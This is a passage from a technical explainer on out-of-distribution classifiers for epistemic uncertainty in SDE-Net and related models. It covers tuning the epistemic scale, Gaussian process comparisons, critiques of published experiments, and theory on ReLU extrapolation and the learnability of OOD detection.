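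Slopes outside the data are often unknown, but the range of the outcome may be known. If a valve and the tank's design keep the pressure between 90 and 150 kilopascals, and the program limits its predictions to the same range, no error can exceed 60 kilopascals. Knowing only this range and treating every pressure in it as equally likely gives a standard deviation of 60/√12, or 17.3 kilopascals, which can be used as σ_e without any assumption about slopes. This value also serves as a check on tuning, since a tuned constant of 0.5 or 300 kilopascals would clearly be wrong.

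### Errors from a held-out region

The tuning route works better if the validation data contain many unfamiliar inputs with known outcomes. One way to get them is to leave out a whole region of the training data instead of random points:

1. Remove all readings above 20 °C.
2. Train the three networks on the remaining readings, with outliers made from those readings alone.
3. Compute c, σ_a and the residuals between 20 and 25 °C, and choose σ_e to match the residuals.
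4. Train the networks again on all the data, and keep this σ_e.

Step 3 has to use the classifier trained without the region, since the final classifier would treat 22 °C as familiar. Repeating the procedure with the coldest readings left out shows how much the constant depends on the choice of region.

Data from a real change of conditions can serve the same purpose. The winter wind in the stratosphere sometimes slows abruptly and reverses, which is called a sudden stratospheric warming. According to Eggen and Midtfjord, this happens about six times per decade, so thirty years of measurements should contain about eighteen such events. One could leave all of them out of the first round of training and tune σ_e on the networks' errors during these events. The constant would then be based on errors from the kind of event that the epistemic term is meant to flag, and the final drift network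 could still learn from all eighteen.

A held-out region measures the error only as far out as the region extends. Suppose a network learns the function x² from data between −1 and 1, and continues in a straight line beyond the data. If the user leaves out everything above 0.8, the line starts there with slope 1.6, and the error at x is (x − 0.8)². The root-mean-square error over the held-out stretch is 0.018. Leaving out everything above 0 gives an error of x² and a root-mean-square error of 0.45. Both choices look reasonable, but the resulting constants differ by a factor of 25, and both are far too small for an input such as x = 3.

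### One constant for every distance

For the same function, the error eventually exceeds any constant. When the network is trained on the full range from −1 to 1, it continues beyond x = 1 as the line 2x − 1, whose slope of 2 matches the curve at the edge of the data. The error there is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which grows without bound. The table compares this error with an epistemic standard deviation of 4, assuming σ_e = 4 and c = 1 at all five inputs.

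| x | True value | Prediction | Error | Error divided by σ_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 | 20 |

The constant gives a suitable error bar at x = 3. At x = 1.5 the error bar is sixteen times the actual error, and at x = 10 it is only a twentieth of the actual error. Raising σ_e to 81 would make the error bar wide enough at x = 10, but more than 300 times too wide at x = 1.5. A classifier with a gradual transition can narrow the error bar near the data, because c may be well below 1 at x = 1.5, but it can't widen the error bar at x = 10, because c cannot exceed 1.

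If outcomes and predictions both stay within a fixed range, as with wind speeds or the pressure in a vented tank, the error is bounded and a constant can match its maximum. The error in a vehicle's predicted position after a steering fault can keep growing for as long as the fault lasts, so it has no fixed maximum for a constant to match.

One could replace the constant with a rate multiplied by the distance to the nearest training point. In the x² example, an error of 4 at a distance of 2 gives a rate of 2 per unit. At x = 10, the error bar would then be 2 × 9 = 18, and the actual error would be 4.5 times the error bar instead of 20 times. However, the program would have to search the training data for the nearest point at every prediction, which loses some of the speed that makes the method attractive. Distances also become less informative as the number of input variables grows.

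Eggen and Midtfjord suggest replacing the classification with a regression that outputs an epistemic standard deviation directly, in the units of the prediction, which would make σ_e unnecessary. They don't specify what the network would be trained to output for the synthetic outliers, which have no outcomes and so no known errors. A target such as the slope bound times the distance would work, but someone would still have to choose the slope, which would set the scale through the training targets instead of σ_e.

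### The prior variance of a Gaussian process

Like the classifier method, Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for regression with error bars, often have a ceiling on their uncertainty. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions, the prior, and each observation narrows the range of plausible functions. In the most common version, the prior has the same variance s² at every input, and the correlation between the function's values at two inputs falls with the distance r between them as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly it falls.

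After a single observation without noise, the standard deviation at distance r is

**s · √(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))**

This is 0 at the observation, 0.47·s half a length scale away, 0.80·s one length scale away and 0.99·s two length scales away. Beyond that it stays just below s, however far away the input is. The prior standard deviation s corresponds to σ_e, and the square root corresponds to c(x), which also rises from near 0 to 1. The length scale plays the same role as the outliers' distance does for the classifier.

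But s is normally estimated from the outcomes, by choosing the values of s and ℓ that make the observed data most probable under the prior. If the engineer switches from kilopascals to pascals, the fitted s automatically becomes 1,000 times as large. The procedure uses the same data that train the predictions, so it needs neither outliers nor a separate validation set. It does assume that the function varies in the same way outside the data as inside, which is false if a relief valve opens at 35 °C.

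A fixed ceiling also suits the Gaussian process better than the neural network in how their predictions behave far from the data. There, a Gaussian process of this kind returns to its prior mean, so s describes how far the true function might be from that mean. A neural network continues along whatever line or curve it has learned, and no constant derived from the spread of the outcomes limits how far its predictions can go.

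With a fixed maximum uncertainty, a Gaussian process can still be overconfident about a function like x². With a prior mean of 0, s = 1 and ℓ = 1, the prediction at x = 10 is practically 0 with a reported standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 100. The remedy is a prior whose variance grows with distance. For example, if the prior consists of straight lines through the origin whose slopes have standard deviation s, the prior standard deviation at x is s·|x|, which has no upper limit. Observations reduce the uncertainty about the slope, but unless they eliminate it, the error bar still widens with distance from the origin. Even this prior would miss the curvature of x², because it contains only straight lines.

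## How well has the method worked in experiments?

In published tests, the OOD classifier has been good at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. SDE-Net rejected far more unfamiliar photographs than an ensemble of five networks. On a simulated time series, the Delay-SDE-net's classifier scored the unfamiliar input higher than the familiar one in 99 per cent of comparisons. But neither paper compares the epistemic error bar σ_e · c(x) on its own with the prediction errors it should match. The results date from 2020 and 2023, and the competing methods are older.

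### Two ways to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. If every foreign input is paired with every familiar one, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in which the foreign input scores higher. Suppose four familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and two foreign inputs score 0.4 and 0.7. The foreign input scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 75 per cent. Random scores would give 50 per cent.

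The true negative rate at 95 per cent true positive rate is the share of foreign inputs that the detector rejects when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, which count as the positives. It is the same measure as the rejection rate in the earlier test of SDE-Net's loss terms. Random scores would give 5 per cent.

The gap between two methods can look small in AUROC but large in rejection rate. With house numbers as familiar images and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 as foreign ones, SDE-Net had an AUROC of 97.8 per cent and the ensemble 94.6, while their rejection rates were 87.5 and 66.5 per cent. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so neither would change if every σ_e were a hundred times too large.

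### SDE-Net on images

Kong and colleagues trained SDE-Net on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on house numbers (SVHN), then mixed the test images with images from another dataset. They repeated the training from five random starting points. Besides the ensemble, they compared it with an ordinary network and four other methods:

- MC-dropout switches off random neurons during prediction and looks at how the results vary.
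- Bayes by backpropagation learns a probability distribution for each weight.
- p-SGLD is a Bayesian method that collects many sets of weights by adding noise to the training updates.
- A prior network learns to output a spread of possible class probabilities, and also trains on noisy outliers.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | SDE-Net rejects | Ensemble rejects | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
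| MNIST | Semeion | 99.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% (ordinary network) |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.8% | 92.7% | 94.5% (p-SGLD) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 66.5% | 66.9% (MC-dropout, prior network) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 64.4% | 65.8% (prior network) |

SDE-Net came first in all four pairings. Its lead of about 20 points on house numbers is several times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 2.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 for CIFAR-100. SDE-Net was slightly less accurate on the familiar images. It classified 94.2 per cent of the house numbers correctly, compared with 95.4 per cent for the ensemble, so it made about a quarter more mistakes.

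SDE-Net's lead seems to require both training on outliers and a network that turns a high diffusion output into scattered predictions. Outliers alone were not enough for the prior network, which trained on the same kind of noisy images and did no better than MC-dropout on CIFAR-10. In the earlier comparison of loss terms, SDE-Net without the outlier terms performed like an ordinary network.

To treat all methods alike, Kong and colleagues scored each image by the probability of its predicted class, not by the diffusion network's output, and took a low probability as a sign of a foreign image. The diffusion network affects this score indirectly, by making the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose that in ten runs on a picture of a frog, the model answers "3" four times, "5" three times and "8" three times, each with probability 0.99. Averaged over the runs, the top answer has a probability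 of about 0.4. But a smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 might also score low, with a probability of 0.5 in every run, although the model has seen thousands of digits. The score therefore mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the table does not show how well the diffusion network would do alone.

Kong and colleagues plot the diffusion output for an artificial dataset of points drawn from two Gaussian distributions. The output is low over the training points and high elsewhere, as intended, though this dataset has only two input variables and a clear boundary.

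The choice of foreign images matters too. The first two rows of the table use Semeion, another collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, which consists of photographed digits. These images show the same ten digits that the network has learned, so it might read some of them correctly, but every rejection counts as a success in the test. A bank using the network to read cheques would count rejecting a legible digit as a false alarm.

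For familiar images, Kong and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and compares that probability with the share that are correct. SDE-Net had the lowest error on house numbers and was about level with the ensemble and MC-dropout on handwritten digits. These results concern the class probabilities for these images, where the random disturbances should be small anyway.

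### Houses presented as songs

The regression test comes closer to measuring the diffusion network. Kong and colleagues trained SDE-Net to predict a song's release year from 90 audio features, and used the Boston Housing dataset as out-of-distribution inputs. They scored each input by how much the predicted year varied between runs. SDE-Net reached an AUROC of 84.4 per cent, against 59.8 for the ensemble and 52 to 57 for the Bayesian methods. It rejected 60.4 per cent of the housing records, while the ensemble rejected 10.9 per cent. They predicted release years about equally well, with a typical error of 8.7 years for SDE-Net and 8.6 for the ensemble.

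Boston Housing has 13 features and the network needs 90, so Kong and colleagues repeated the 13 features six times and filled the other 12 places with zeros. No song has this pattern, so a detector could pass the test by responding to the padding. No real application would produce such an input.

The padding does not make the test trivial for a classifier trained on noisy songs, however. If the housing features, like the audio features, have mean 0 and variance 1, the squares of a song's 90 features add up to 90 on average. Noise with variance 4 raises that average to 450 for the synthetic outliers, but the average for padded housing records is only 78. A classifier that used only the size of the inputs would therefore classify most of the houses as songs. SDE-Net probably relied on other differences, such as how the features vary together or the extreme values in some records.

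An AUROC of 84.4 per cent can still mean many false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. The test mixes 51,630 songs with 506 foreign records from Boston Housing. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the songs flags about 2,580 songs and 306 housing records, so only 11 per cent of the alarms are correct. Kong and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct alarms over all thresholds. SDE-Net scored 21.3 per cent and the ensemble 1.3 per cent. Random scores would give about 1 per cent, the share of housing records in the mix.

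A house has no release year, so this experiment has no correct answer from which to compute a prediction error. It can show that the variance is larger for houses than for songs, but not that the variance is the right size for either.

### Finding mistakes on familiar images

SDE-Net had a much smaller advantage at detecting its own misclassifications. All the images in this test came from the familiar dataset, and the detector had to give misclassified images higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones.

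| AUROC for finding mistakes | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble | 97.5% | 91.0% |
| p-SGLD | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| SDE-Net | 96.8% | 92.3% |

Kong and colleagues rate p-SGLD best overall, although the ensemble has the highest AUROC on handwritten digits. However, they recommend SDE-Net in practice because p-SGLD and ensembles need more memory or computing time. Most gaps between the leading methods are no larger than the variation between training runs.

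We should expect this result, given how the classifier learns. Many mistakes on familiar images probably occur because a digit is blurred or badly written, which is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Such images are part of the training distribution, and the min-max loss lowers c on them. A perfect OOD classifier would give them a low score even when the predicted digit is wrong.

### Choosing which songs to label

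Active learning is the one SDE-Net experiment in which separating the two kinds of uncertainty should help directly, because it uses them for different purposes. Kong and colleagues started with 50 labelled songs. After every 100 passes through the labelled data, the model chose 50 more from the remaining training songs, favouring those with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. They measured the error in the predicted release year on the whole test set.

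SDE-Net's error fell steadily as it received more labels. The two Bayesian methods, p-SGLD and Bayes by backpropagation, had hardly improved after 100 rounds. The ordinary network and the ensemble started getting worse after several rounds, which Kong and colleagues attribute to overfitting on uninformative songs. They plot these results but don't tabulate the final errors. If every round added 50 songs, 100 rounds would bring the total to 5,050 labels, or about 1 per cent of the 463,715 training songs.

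For this purpose the classifier has to train only on the songs that already have labels, though it does not need the labels themselves. If it trained on all the available songs, every candidate would look familiar and the epistemic term could not guide the choice of which songs to label next.

The comparison does not show why SDE-Net did better. A model's error after each round depends on which songs it selected and how well it learns from a small dataset. The ensemble got worse with more data, so it seems to learn poorly from small datasets. Training SDE-Net on randomly chosen songs would separate the two explanations, but Kong and colleagues do not mention such a run. Their result supports SDE-Net as a complete system for learning from few labels more strongly than it supports using the epistemic estimate to choose which songs to label.

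### The Delay-SDE-net on a simulated series

Eggen and Midtfjord tested their classifier's output c directly. They simulated 110 years of daily values for two related quantities, using known formulas for the expected change and the noise. They trained on the first 90 years, then used ten years to choose settings and ten to test. They compared the Delay-SDE-net with SDE-Net and with a vector autoregressive (VAR) model, a standard statistical method that forecasts each quantity as a weighted sum of past values.

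| Measure | VAR | SDE-Net | Delay-SDE-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, 1 day ahead | 0.70 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| Forecast error, 7 days ahead | 2.72 | 3.40 | 2.63 |
| Error in the noise variance, 1 day ahead | 0.58 | 3.03 | 0.26 |
| Error in the noise variance, 7 days ahead | 6.30 | 6.45 | 3.63 |
| AUROC of the OOD classifier | none | 90.1% | 99.2% |

The Delay-SDE-net's forecasts were only 3 to 6 per cent better than the VAR model's. SDE-Net did much worse than both, probably because it receives only the current state, while the simulated series depends on four past days. The simulation also suits the Delay-SDE-net unusually well. The simulation's formulas are small neural networks that take the time and the last four values as inputs, so the Delay-SDE-net's model family contains the true process.

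The noise estimate improved more. One day ahead, the error in the variance was less than half that of the VAR model, whose noise formula depends only on the day of the year.

To measure the AUROC, Eggen and Midtfjord replaced parts of the test series with data from the same process with 2.5 times the noise. They report replacing 3.9 per cent of the data, but the ten intervals they list add up to 106 of 3,650 days, or 2.9 per cent. Neighbouring days share most of their past values, so the number of independent unusual events in the test is closer to ten than to a hundred.

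The researchers chose intervals that differed from the training data. Their printed condition requires a value to be both above the maximum and below the minimum of the training series, which is impossible, so they presumably meant values outside that range. If so, a program that only compared each value with the training minimum and maximum might catch many of the unusual days. The table doesn't compare the classifier with such a program.

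The gap between 90.1 and 99.2 per cent could have several causes. The Delay-SDE-net's classifier receives four past days and trains on outliers at a minimum distance from the data, while SDE-Net's receives one day and trains on plain noisy copies. Testing an SDE-Net with four past days, or a Delay-SDE-net with plain noise, would show which difference mattered more.

Eggen and Midtfjord could also have used the simulation to test the epistemic standard deviation, σ_e · c. They knew the true formula for the expected change, so they could have computed the trained drift network's error on each unusual day, without any noise, and compared it with σ_e · c. They made the corresponding comparison for the noise variance but evaluated the epistemic part only by AUROC. A high c on the replaced days shows that their inputs were unfamiliar, but the drift network may still have predicted some of them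 well.

In another simulation, the researchers measured how much forecasts worsen as the time step grows. They trained the model on 700 paths with a step of 0.01 and tested it on 300 others. The typical error at the end of a path was 2.0 with the original step, 6.0 with a step of 0.05 and 78 with a single step of 5. Some of this growth occurred because the networks had learned from past values 0.01 apart but received values up to 5 apart at longer steps. Such inputs would have been a good test for the classifier, but it was apparently not used, since the training settings for this study list only the drift and noise networks.

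### Ten years of stratospheric wind

The real-world test used daily wind and temperature in the stratosphere at 60° north. Eggen and Midtfjord trained the models on the years 1979 to 2008 and forecast the wind one to seven days ahead for 2009 to 2018. They judged the error bars by the typical difference between the predicted variance and the squared forecast error.

This measure favours models with accurate forecasts. Suppose one model's errors and error bars are always twice the size of another's. The error bars match the errors equally well in both models, but the first model's score is four times as bad because the measure uses squares. The last column removes this effect by dividing each published score by the model's mean squared forecast error.

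| Days ahead | Model | Forecast error (m/s) | Error in predicted variance | Divided by mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VAR | 2.31 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 1 | SDE-Net | 2.25 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 1 | Delay-SDE-net | 1.48 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | VAR | 4.40 | 58 | 3.0 |
| 3 | SDE-Net | 4.64 | 63 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Delay-SDE-net | 4.10 | 44 | 2.6 |
| 7 | VAR | 6.82 | 148 | 3.2 |
| 7 | SDE-Net | 7.93 | 179 | 2.8 |
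| 7 | Delay-SDE-net | 6.73 | 130 | 2.9 |

The Delay-SDE-net forecast the wind best at every horizon, though its lead over the VAR model shrank from 36 per cent at one day to about 1 per cent at seven. Its published variance scores are also the lowest at every horizon, but most of that advantage comes from its better forecasts and disappears after the division. The three models are then equal at one day, within the rounding of the published figures. At three days the Delay-SDE-net is still about 11 per cent better than SDE-Net, and at seven days SDE-Net is slightly better.

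The best possible score in the last column depends on how the noise varies over the year. If the errors were normal and equally variable all year, even a perfect variance forecast would score 1.41, because individual squared errors vary around their average. If half the year had no noise, a perfect forecast would score 2. The wind is far more variable in winter than in summer, so a score near 3 may not be as poor as it looks.

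The predicted variance in this table is (σ_a + σ_e · c)², so the table does not score σ_e · c separately. Eggen and Midtfjord explain that the true values of the two parts are unknown for real data. They could still have computed the same score with σ_e set to 0. An unchanged score would have meant that the classifier contributed nothing measurable to the error bars. They also used σ_e · c for SDE-Net in place of its original estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is based on the spread of repeated runs, so the comparison does not test that estimate.

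The evidence for the epistemic term comes from plots. In the plot for 2012, the noise network underestimates the forecast errors around a sudden stratospheric warming early in the year and again at the end of the year, and the epistemic term rises both times, as it should. But the plots use the enlarged σ_e mentioned earlier, so they show only the times at which c rises. The paper doesn't report how many warmings the classifier flagged or how often it raised an alarm in ordinary weather. Both would be easy to count given the dates of the warmings.

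### EpiOut and the quadcopter

Das and colleagues tested EpiOut on artificial and real datasets with few input variables, and report advantages over existing approaches. In their quadcopter simulation, the controller learns unknown disturbances in flight. It stores each new measurement with the probability c(x) described earlier, because measurements use limited resources, such as a communication channel shared by several sensors.

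Unlike the AUROC, this task depends on the actual values of c. If the sensors deliver 1,000 measurements per second and c is 0.02 in a familiar place, the controller stores 20 of them per second. If c were 0.01, it would store 10. Halving every output leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a detector with a perfect AUROC could still fill the memory with redundant data.

A good baseline for this rule is a controller that stores measurements at random times with the same average frequency. If both controllers use the noise output in the same way and the quadcopter follows its path more closely with EpiOut's measurements than with the random ones, the classifier has selected useful places to measure.

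A good result on this task would be evidence that c(x) helps identify where data are missing. We would learn little from it about error bars in physical units, because EpiOut has no σ_e.

### Tests by other researchers

Eggen and Midtfjord also tested SDE-Net independently, following the regression example of Kong and colleagues. SDE-Net's classifier reached an AUROC of 90.1 per cent on a kind of data that its inventors had not used, which supports the claim that a classifier trained on noisy copies can recognise other unusual inputs. Eggen and Midtfjord did not repeat the tests on images or songs, and their results for forecasting and noise were much less favourable to SDE-Net.

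The researchers mention several extensions of SDE-Net from 2021 and 2022, some of which focus on aleatoric uncertainty. They say that these variants, like SDE-Net, do not train the prediction and the uncertainty separately. They leave testing their own model on other datasets and in other fields to future work. They also mention promising early results in predicting stratospheric wind from infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), but these results concern the forecasts, not the error bars.

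A broader objection is that current methods cannot adequately measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in classification. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) reaches this conclusion after reviewing 53 papers, most of them on recordings such as brain waves and heart rhythms. It cites experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, and an argument by Wimmer and others that high aleatoric uncertainty prevents current methods from estimating the epistemic part. If so, a doctor who relied on these estimates to decide whether to order a new recording because of noise, or a second opinion because the model lacks knowledge, would often take the wrong action.

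SDE-Net's image experiments do not resolve this objection, because their score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A direct test would check that the aleatoric estimate is high only for blurred digits from the familiar dataset, and the epistemic estimate only for sharp pictures of unfamiliar objects. The Delay-SDE-net is less prone to this problem. It does regression, and its classifier never receives the outcomes, so noise in them cannot change c. That noise can still affect the epistemic error bar when the user tunes σ_e to the forecast errors.

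de Jong and colleagues also argue that the evaluation should match the intended use. A system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor needs scores that separate likely mistakes from reliable answers. A system that shows the doctor its uncertainty needs numbers that a person can interpret. The detection tests of SDE-Net and the Delay-SDE-net are closest to the first use, though they reward the rejection of unfamiliar inputs even when the prediction is correct. An epistemic standard deviation in kilopascals or metres per second belongs to the second use, and testing it requires unfamiliar inputs with known outcomes.

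## What happens when real outliers differ from the synthetic ones?

The training loss constrains the OOD classifier only where there are training inputs or synthetic outliers. Elsewhere, the classifier's output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. A real outlier may fall there, and its epistemic error bar could then be anything from zero to σ_e.

### Two classifiers with the same training loss

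Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the outliers lie between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3. At x = 10, the densities p_in and p_out are both zero, so neither the linear loss nor cross-entropy constrains the output there.

Two small ReLU networks show how much freedom this leaves. In network A, the unbounded output z is 10·(|x| − 1.5) everywhere. Network B has the same z up to |x| = 3, but beyond that its z falls by 10 for each unit increase in |x|.

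| x | c from network A | c from network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every training input and every outlier, so any loss computed from these data is the same for both. At x = 10, with σ_e = 20 kilopascals, network A gives an epistemic standard deviation of 20 kilopascals and network B gives 0.

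Outliers made with Gaussian noise have no sharp edge, but the problem remains. In the earlier bell-curve example, the outliers follow N(0,5), and the theoretical best output at x = 10 is almost exactly 1. But a set of 10,000 outliers has only about an 8 per cent chance of containing any beyond ±10.

Weight decay favours network A, because network B needs two extra ReLU units to bend at 3 and −3. But preferring simple networks can also lead to the wrong answer. If all the outliers lay between 2 and 3, the simplest solution would be z = 10·(x − 1.5), which gives c = 0 at x = −10. The outliers therefore have to surround the data, which becomes harder as the number of variables grows. With 90 variables, there are 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, combinations of high and low values, and a training set can include outliers for only a tiny fraction of them.

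de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, describe networks that fit the training data equally well as "consistent" hypotheses, and take the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. One could apply this idea to the OOD classifier by training several and checking where they disagree. But de Mathelin and colleagues argue that ordinary ensembles are too uniform, because weight decay and small starting weights confine them to similar solutions. In the example, every member might resemble network A. An ensemble of classifiers would also give up part of the method's savings in computation.

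### ReLU networks far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a theorem about how ReLU networks behave at very large distances from the data. Such a network is linear in each of a finite number of convex regions, and a straight line that leaves a convex region can never return to it. Any straight line away from the data therefore eventually stays in one region, where the score of each class changes at a constant rate. As the distance grows, the class with the fastest-growing score approaches a probability of 1.

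The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that inputs can grow without limit and no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes very unlikely in a normally trained network.

The result also applies to an OOD classifier built from ReLU units, because a sigmoid output is equivalent to a two-class softmax with one score fixed at 0. Far from the data, c approaches either 0 or 1 unless z levels off exactly. The theorem does not determine which, and networks A and B are both consistent with it.

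Training on outliers can move this overconfidence farther from the training data but not prevent it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by a growing factor until an image classifier reached 99.9 per cent confidence in some class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was 1.5, and adding training on noise images chosen to be especially misleading raised it to 3 × 10¹⁵. The same training raised the factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

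Many inputs have a limited range. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that a program can easily check whether an image's pixels are within their permitted range. If the thermometer in the tank example only works between −40 and 60 °C, the program can likewise reject a reading of 450 °C without a classifier. This check removes the most extreme cases but cannot detect unfamiliar inputs within the range.

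A different architecture could guarantee the right behaviour at large distances. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bumps centred on stored points, and each bump fades to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that its class probabilities become almost equal far from all the stored points. An OOD classifier could set z to 5 minus a sum of bumps over the training data, and c would then approach 0.993 in every direction. However, this requires comparing each new input with the stored points. Hein and colleagues left a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an open problem.

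### When can a detector be learned at all?

Part of the difficulty applies to learners in general, not just neural networks. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study the problem using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this theory, a problem is learnable if a learner with enough examples can get as close as desired to the best achievable error. They find a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and prove that it is not learnable in several scenarios.

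A small example shows how learning can be impossible. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of the inputs in use are foreign, and the learner has only familiar inputs to train on. Consider two possible worlds:

- All foreign inputs equal 5. The best detector accepts everything between −1 and 1 and makes no errors.
- All foreign inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The best detector rejects that whole strip and is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, because it also rejects a quarter of the familiar inputs.

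The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner produces the same detector in both, however much familiar data it has. If the detector accepts the strip, its error rate is 50 per cent in the world where 12.5 per cent is possible. If it rejects the strip, its error rate is 12.5 per cent in the world where a perfect detector exists.

This argument assumes that the learner has no foreign inputs to train on, that foreign inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and that the detector must approach the best error in every possible world. If foreign inputs never fell between −1 and 1, for example, a detector that accepted exactly that range would be right in every world. Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

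Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the number of examples a learner needs depend on the case (non-uniform learnability), instead of requiring one number that suffices for every case (uniform learnability). This turns several of the negative results into positive ones. For example, suppose a detector with two input variables accepts everything within a certain radius of a training point. The radius has to be smaller than the gap between familiar and foreign inputs, and covering the same area with half the radius takes about four times as many points. A finite number of points is therefore enough for any given gap, but that number grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

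Training on synthetic outliers turns outlier detection into ordinary classification, but the only outliers the usual guarantees cover are those generated in the same way. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, includes a classifier with an extra class for outliers and describes it as an upper bound "of sorts" on what is achievable when the outlier distribution is known during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a classifier also works on other outliers.

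### Training on noise and testing on photographs

Kong and colleagues tested this in the supplement to their paper. They trained SDE-Net on handwritten digits with three kinds of outlier: noisy copies of the digits, images of pure noise, and real photographs of house numbers. The table shows the share of foreign images that SDE-Net rejected while accepting 95 per cent of the digits.

| Foreign test images | No training outliers | Noisy copies | Pure noise | House numbers |
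|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.3% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Other handwritten digits (Semeion) | 93.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | not reported | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The mismatch between training and test outliers lowered SDE-Net's performance by at most about 2 percentage points. The prior network, which also trains on outliers, was more sensitive to the mismatch. It rejected all the house numbers after training on house numbers, but only 89 to 90 per cent after training on either kind of noise. Kong and colleagues conclude that SDE-Net is robust to the choice of outliers.

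The house numbers and Semeion digits are easy foreign images, however, since SDE-Net rejected over 90 per cent of them without training on any outliers. As in the other image tests, the score was the probability of the predicted class, not c. The test also doesn't compare near outliers with far ones, because the noisy copies are farther from their originals than the pure noise images are from a typical digit (about 56 units versus 30, if brightness runs from 0 to 1).

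Hein and colleagues used more varied synthetic outliers. Half of each training batch consisted of smoothed noise or images with shuffled pixels, and the network learned to give every class the same probability on them. The detector again used the probability of the predicted class. The table gives rejection rates at the same 95 per cent threshold.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
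|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.9% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 21.7% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | 28.0% |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, training on noise made the network far better at rejecting images of house numbers, although none were in its training data. It did not improve rejection of CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble those in CIFAR-10. Similarly, with handwritten digits as the familiar dataset, training on noise clearly improved rejection of clothing images but barely improved rejection of letters. This fits the one-dimensional example, in which outliers between 2 and 3 leave the classifier unconstrained between 1 and 2 and beyond 3.

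Another test, in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), used a method more like the OOD classifier. Ray trained a small network with cross-entropy to output a number near 0 for CIFAR-10 images and near 1 for outliers. The network takes three summary numbers as input instead of the image, including the distance of the image's features from those of the known classes. The AUROC on new images of house numbers was 91.6 per cent when the training outliers were both house numbers and noise, and 92.2 per cent when they were noise alone.

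Ray nevertheless claims that noise alone is insufficient, which this comparison does not support. Each figure comes from one training run. When Ray trained the version with house numbers five times, its average AUROC over all the foreign datasets had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a difference of 0.6 points may be due to chance. Noise plausibly works well because the small network has little room to extrapolate badly. If a larger distance means a less familiar image for noise, the same is probably true for house numbers, whereas a classifier that works on raw pixels has no such distance to use.

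### Real data as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich made training on real foreign data popular under the name outlier exposure, in a paper published in 2019. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the general form of the loss:

**classification loss on familiar data + λ · penalty on outliers**

The penalty, weighted by λ, measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from being equal. Lee and colleagues used the same warning signal. Hein and colleagues developed their method at the same time as outlier exposure, and they describe the main difference as the source of the outliers. Outlier exposure used large existing image collections, while their method used noise.

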